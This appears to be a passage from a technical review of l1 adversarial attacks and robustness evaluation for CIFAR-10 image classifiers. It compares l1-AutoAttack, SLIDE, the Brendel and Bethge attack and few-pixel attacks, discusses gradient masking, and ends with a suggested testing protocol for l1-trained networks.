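- ALMA also uses a penalty, but it adjusts the penalty's weight as it runs, depending on whether the current image fools the network.
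- FAB treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current image, jumps to the nearest point on it and repeats. The version used here aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The Brendel and Bethge attack follows the boundary itself. Its usual way of finding a misclassified starting image, which samples random noise, crashed in these tests, so Croce and Hein started it from CIFAR-100 images instead.

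The pointwise attack and l1-Square use no gradients. At each iteration, l1-Square shifts part of the perturbation into a randomly placed square window and keeps the result if it reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. The windows get smaller as the attack proceeds. An earlier l2 version clipped its perturbations to the box, which worked poorly for l1. Croce and Hein therefore triple the size of each candidate perturbation before projecting it exactly. The projection then removes more of the small changes, which makes the perturbation sparser and the attack stronger.

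### l1-AutoAttack and the need for a gradient-free attack

l1-AutoAttack combines two versions of l1-APGD with FAB and l1-Square. All the settings are fixed in advance, so nobody has to tune it for a particular defence. One version of l1-APGD raises the usual cross-entropy loss. The other raises a targeted loss, which Al-Najjar and Jelasity write as

$$-\,\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

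Here z_y and z_t are the network's raw outputs for the correct class and the target class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest outputs. Multiplying every output by the same number leaves this loss unchanged, so a network can't weaken the attack just by making its outputs larger.

The table gives robust accuracy at radius 12 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One network is the PreAct ResNet-18 that Croce and Hein trained on l1-APGD. The other uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps the largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero (its k is unrelated to the update share).

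| Part of l1-AutoAttack | Budget per image | l1-APGD-trained | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD, cross-entropy | 5 runs of 100 steps | 60.8% | 32.2% |
| l1-APGD, targeted loss | 5 runs of 100 steps | 60.8% | 33.4% |
| FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps | 65.9% | 78.6% |
| l1-Square | 5,000 queries | 71.8% | 20.2% |
| All four | | 60.3% | 16.9% |

With k-winners-take-all, a tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient poorly predicts the output a short distance away. The network classifies 79.4% of clean images correctly. FAB lowered that accuracy by less than a percentage point. ALMA lowered it to 74.5% after 100 steps and 75.0% after 1,000, so running it longer did not help. Testing with ALMA alone would have overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 58 percentage points.

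The two versions of l1-APGD together reduced the network's accuracy to 27.2%. Adding FAB and l1-Square reduced it further to 16.9%, with l1-Square responsible for nearly all of the drop. On the other eleven CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison, the same addition lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The gradient-free l1-Square therefore mostly guards against overestimating the robustness of networks that mask gradients.

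That safeguard depends on a strong gradient-free attack. Croce and Hein also adapted ZO-ADMM, which shrinks a perturbation using only the network's outputs, and the k-winners-take-all network kept 78.5% accuracy against it. ZO-ADMM usually found an adversarial example but couldn't reduce the perturbation's l1 norm to 12 within 5,000 queries. l1-Square beat both ZO-ADMM and the pointwise attack on all twelve networks.

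Running SLIDE with ten random restarts instead of one lowered the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy from 33.3% to 22.5%. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points for the four networks with l1 training and by 4.2 to 7.3 points for the remaining seven. A large drop suggests that single runs often get stuck, although the drops for masked and ordinary networks could overlap considerably in a bigger sample.

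### The l1-APGD-trained network, attack by attack

The attacks outside the ensemble give similar results for the network trained on l1-APGD. In the high-budget comparison, SLIDE and the Brendel and Bethge attack each had ten restarts of 100 steps, ALMA had 1,000 steps, and EAD had 1,000 steps for each of its nine values of c.

| Attack | 100 steps, ε = 12 | High budget, ε = 12 | High budget, ε = 8 |
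|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE | 66.6% | 65.9% | 72.9% |
| EAD | 64.6% (900 steps) | 63.3% | 71.6% |
| ALMA | 65.0% | 61.4% | 71.8% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 62.4% | 59.9% | 70.6% |
| l1-AutoAttack | – | 60.3% | 70.6% |
| Worst case over five outside attacks | – | 59.7% | 70.6% |

Worst-case robust accuracy counts an image as robust only if SLIDE, EAD, ALMA, the Brendel and Bethge attack and the pointwise attack all fail on it. For the l1-APGD-trained network it is 59.7%, 6 points below the accuracy under SLIDE alone, so the choice of attack still matters for a network that has not collapsed. But its accuracy stays between 59.9% and 65.9% under attacks that use penalties, boundary walks and projected steps, whereas the accuracy of the collapsed SLIDE-trained network fell to nearly zero under l1-APGD. If the l1-APGD-trained network had a hidden weakness of that size, all these attacks would have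 to have missed it.

At radius 12, the five outside attacks fooled the network on at least six images that l1-AutoAttack missed. Croce and Hein suggest that the network has slightly overfitted to l1-APGD, in which case an ensemble built around that attack would somewhat overestimate the network's robustness.

The 0.6-point gap is weak evidence for this, and it disappears at radius 8. l1-AutoAttack also trails the outside attacks by 0.7 points on a network trained against l∞ perturbations without l1-APGD, and by 0.3 points on an l2-trained one. l1-AutoAttack has less than half the total budget of the other five attacks, which could explain such small gaps.

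Comparing l1-APGD with the Brendel and Bethge attack on different networks is more informative. If training on l1-APGD made a network specifically resistant to it, l1-APGD should lose its usual advantage on that network. With 100 steps each, l1-APGD lowered the accuracy of the l1-APGD-trained network by 1.1 points more than the Brendel and Bethge attack did. Its advantage was 0.5 to 1.7 points on the three jointly trained networks and 3.8 to 8.1 points on the seven networks trained only on l2 or l∞. The advantage shrinks after l1 training, but it shrinks about as much when the training used other l1 attacks. With the high budget, l1-AutoAttack matches or beats the Brendel and Bethge attack on the joint networks but loses by 0.4 points on the l1-APGD-trained network, so slight overfitting to l1-APGD remains possible.

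### Where l1 training adds robustness

SLIDE's update share provides a way to look for weak spots at different densities. The strongest setting is k = 0.03 for the l1-APGD-trained network but k = 0.01 for all seven unmasked networks trained only on l2 or l∞. Averaging Croce and Hein's results by type of training shows what lies behind this difference:

| Training (number of networks) | k = 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
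|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only (4) | 37.3% | 27.3% | 19.3% | 24.3% | 60.1% |
| l2 only (3) | 52.5% | 43.5% | 38.7% | 50.6% | 68.9% |
| l1, l2 and l∞ (3) | 65.7% | 60.4% | 54.4% | 53.5% | 64.4% |
| l1-APGD (1) | 74.5% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 64.4% | 65.7% |

At k = 0.1, where each step changes 307 coordinates, all four rows lie between 60% and 69%, and the l1-APGD-trained network does no better than the l2-trained networks. At k = 0.01, it is 28 points ahead of the l2-trained networks and 47 points ahead of the l∞-trained networks. So l1 training mostly removed a weakness to sparse steps that the other networks still have. The best k moved towards denser steps because sparse steps became less effective, and there is no sign here that training created a new weakness to dense steps.

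SLIDE is a limited test, however, because its update share sets the density of each step, not of the finished perturbation. According to *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024), Jiang and colleagues showed that l1-AutoAttack can find dense adversarial perturbations that SLIDE misses. The table could therefore miss a weakness to dense perturbations.

Shirian and colleagues used a more direct method, capping the change to any single value. The exact projection includes the cap c by replacing the room r_i in each coordinate with the smaller of r_i and c. The attack can then use the l1 budget left over from capped values on other values. Clipping a finished perturbation doesn't allow this, and in their tests it preserved up to 88 percentage points less of the attack's success than including the cap in the projection.

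Their main experiments use undefended networks and an l1 radius of 4 on the two CIFAR datasets. For each attack, they looked for the tightest cap that preserved 95% of its success. The cap was tighter for l1-APGD than for SLIDE in all six combinations of network and dataset. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, for example, it was 8/255 for l1-APGD and 32/255 for SLIDE. This fits the idea that SLIDE's sparse steps make it hard to spread a perturbation widely.

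Capping the change to each value sometimes made l1-APGD more successful. On an ImageNet vision transformer, its success rate rose from 63.5% to 67.3% with a cap of 4/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped attack must have missed some adversarial examples. Even the strongest l1 attack in common use can therefore fail to find dense perturbations. At radius 12, an attack that uses its whole budget would have to change at least 96 values with a cap of 32/255, and at least 383 with a cap of 8/255. Running the attack with both caps on l1-trained networks would test Jiang and colleagues' claim about weakness to dense perturbations without relying on SLIDE.

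### Attacks that change only a few pixels

The l0 threat model, at the sparse extreme, limits only the number of changed pixels. Zhong and Liu's l0 attack stores which pixels to change separately from how much to change them. It updates the amounts with sign steps and selects the pixels with the highest continuously adjusted scores. Their standard test combines two versions of this attack with Sparse-RS, a gradient-free random search, and gives each of the three up to 10,000 iterations.

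They tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained at l1 radius 12, one with l1-APGD and one with Fast-EG-l1, Jiang and colleagues' single-step method. The first classifies only 80.7% of clean images correctly, so it is not Croce and Hein's network.

| Training | Clean | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD | 80.7% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 16.9% |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 76.2% | 43.2% | 28.0% | 16.8% |
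| l2 (four networks) | 89.8–95.2% | 30.6–43.8% | 13.8–25.5% | 4.9–14.1% |
| l∞ (four networks) | 84.6–92.4% | 22.6–25.0% | 11.3–13.0% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Few-pixel attacks, best method | 89.8–90.3% | 71.6% | 63.7% | 61.7% |

With 15 or 20 changed pixels, the l1-trained networks beat all the l2- and l∞-trained ones, despite their lower clean accuracy. With 10, the best l2-trained network is slightly ahead of Fast-EG-l1. Both l1-trained networks are still far behind the best network trained on few-pixel attacks, as expected, because most of these perturbations lie outside the l1 ball. Four pixels hold twelve colour values, so an l1 radius of 12 covers every possible change to four pixels, but changing ten pixels can produce an l1 norm of up to 30, and changing twenty up to 60.

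Fast-EG-l1 does surprisingly well against sparse attacks. It was 5.5 points behind l1-APGD training in Jiang and colleagues' l1 comparison, but the two are practically equal when 20 pixels are changed. With 10 pixels changed, both networks still correctly classify about 57% of the images they get right when clean. Single-step training with denser perturbations doesn't seem to have specifically weakened the network against very sparse changes.

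Zhong and Liu's results also provide a check for gradient masking from outside the l1 literature. When attacks could change 20 pixels, the l1-APGD-trained network kept 25.0% accuracy under Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, and 17.9% under the stronger gradient-based attack, as is normal when gradients are useful. Their own best network kept 61.8% under Sparse-RS but at least 81.7% under the gradient-based attacks, which they attribute to gradient masking.

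### Testing at more than one radius

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that robust accuracy at a single radius is an unreliable way to rank defences. They recommend reporting the whole curve. If d(x) is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation that any attack has found for image x, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of test images with } d(x) > \varepsilon.$$

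Attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation produce the curve of robust accuracy against radius in one run, whereas l1-APGD needs a separate run for each radius. Scionis and colleagues combine several such attacks under a fixed budget of passes through the network, and give more passes to the attacks that lower the curve fastest.

In Croce and Hein's tests, the ranking of two networks changed with the attack radius. Under 100 steps of l1-APGD, the jointly trained AVG network scored 50.4% at radius 12 and the MSD network 49.7%. At radius 16, AVG scored 38.9% and MSD 40.9%. Differences this small on 1,000 images may be due to chance, but a ranking based on radius 12 alone would be just as unreliable.

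Scionis and colleagues tested their l1 ensemble on 13 defences for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It matched or beat l1-AutoAttack on 8 of them with a budget of 4,000 passes per image, and on all 13 with 12,000. The larger budget exceeds the roughly 9,250 passes that l1-AutoAttack's settings allow at one radius, so extra computation may explain part of the improvement. The attacks were scored on whole curves, and the counts do not measure how much l1-AutoAttack overestimates robustness at radius 12.

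The budget measure builds on *AttackBench* (2024), which compares gradient-based attacks in the l0, l1, l2 and l∞ norms. Its five CIFAR-10 networks include an undefended one and one with masked gradients. The benchmark also records how often each attack succeeds with no limit on perturbation size, to check that the attack works properly. Faster attacks may also help. In l∞ tests on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, Al-Najjar and Jelasity's untargeted APGD came within 0.2 points of the targeted version in a seventh of the time. Nobody has yet shown the same for l1.

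### A testing protocol for l1-trained networks

These results suggest the following tests for a CIFAR-10 network trained at radius 12. The times are for 1,000 images on a PreAct ResNet-18 and are based on Croce and Hein's measurements.

1. Run the full l1-AutoAttack and the training attack on the same images, using at least 1,000 of them. If accuracy is high under the training attack and close to zero under l1-AutoAttack, the network has collapsed.
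2. Add the Brendel and Bethge attack, with ten restarts of 100 steps, and count an image as robust only if it survives everything. This takes about 25 minutes. Croce and Hein found that ten short runs worked much better than one run of 1,000 steps.
3. Compare l1-Square with l1-APGD. If l1-Square leaves the network with lower accuracy, the gradients are probably misleading. The gradient-based scores are then poor estimates of robustness, and the tester should give l1-Square more queries and design an attack for that particular defence.
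4. Run SLIDE with k between 0.001 and 0.1, then l1-APGD with caps of 32/255 and 8/255. Together these take about three minutes. Add any newly fooled images to the worst case, and investigate any density at which many of them appear.
5. Repeat the main test at radii 8 and 16, or use minimum-norm attacks to draw the whole curve.
6. Report few-pixel attacks separately. Once an attacker may change more than four pixels, some of the allowed perturbations lie outside the l1 ball of radius 12, so a low score does not contradict the l1 result.
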